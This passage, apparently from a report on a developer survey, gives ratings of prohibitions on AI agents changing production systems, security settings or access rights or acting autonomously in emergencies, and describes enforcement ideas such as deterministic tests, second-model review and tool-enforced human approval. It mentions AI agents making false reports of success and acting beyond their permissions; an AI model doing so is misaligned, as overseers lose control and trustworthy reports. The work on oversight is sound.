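| Change production systems, critical infrastructure, security settings or access rights on its own | 84 | 91% | 86% |
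| Communicate with stakeholders or make emergency decisions autonomously | 84 | 81% | 84% |

The percentages exclude developers who were unsure. All five prohibitions concern what the AI may decide, and none depends on whether it gives the same answer twice. In this respect, the developers' position is closer to the separation of generator and gate than to the draft Annex 22.

Support for the prohibitions is high, but in each category it is lower than the average for all guidelines. In development work, for example, 84% of the ratings favoured adopting the prohibition, compared with 93% for all guidelines. One developer wanted AI to make more logistical decisions, and another wanted agents to be able to repair production systems while a person stayed in control.

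The respondents were general software developers, not safety engineers, so the figures don't show what people who release robot programs would accept. Only 8.3% of the invited Microsoft developers responded in 2026, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The developers also rated what they wanted to do, which may differ from what they do under a deadline.

The developers' descriptions of how they would enforce the prohibitions are more directly useful. Some would run deterministic tests on AI output or use automated builds to expose false reports of success. One wanted tools rather than prompt instructions to enforce human approval. Others would have a second AI model review the first one's work. Another expected that people could not keep up with the volume and wanted good automated evaluations to act as the gate. Review by a second model would satisfy Choudhuri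 and colleagues' rule against self-certification, but the gate would be deterministic only if it used fixed tests.
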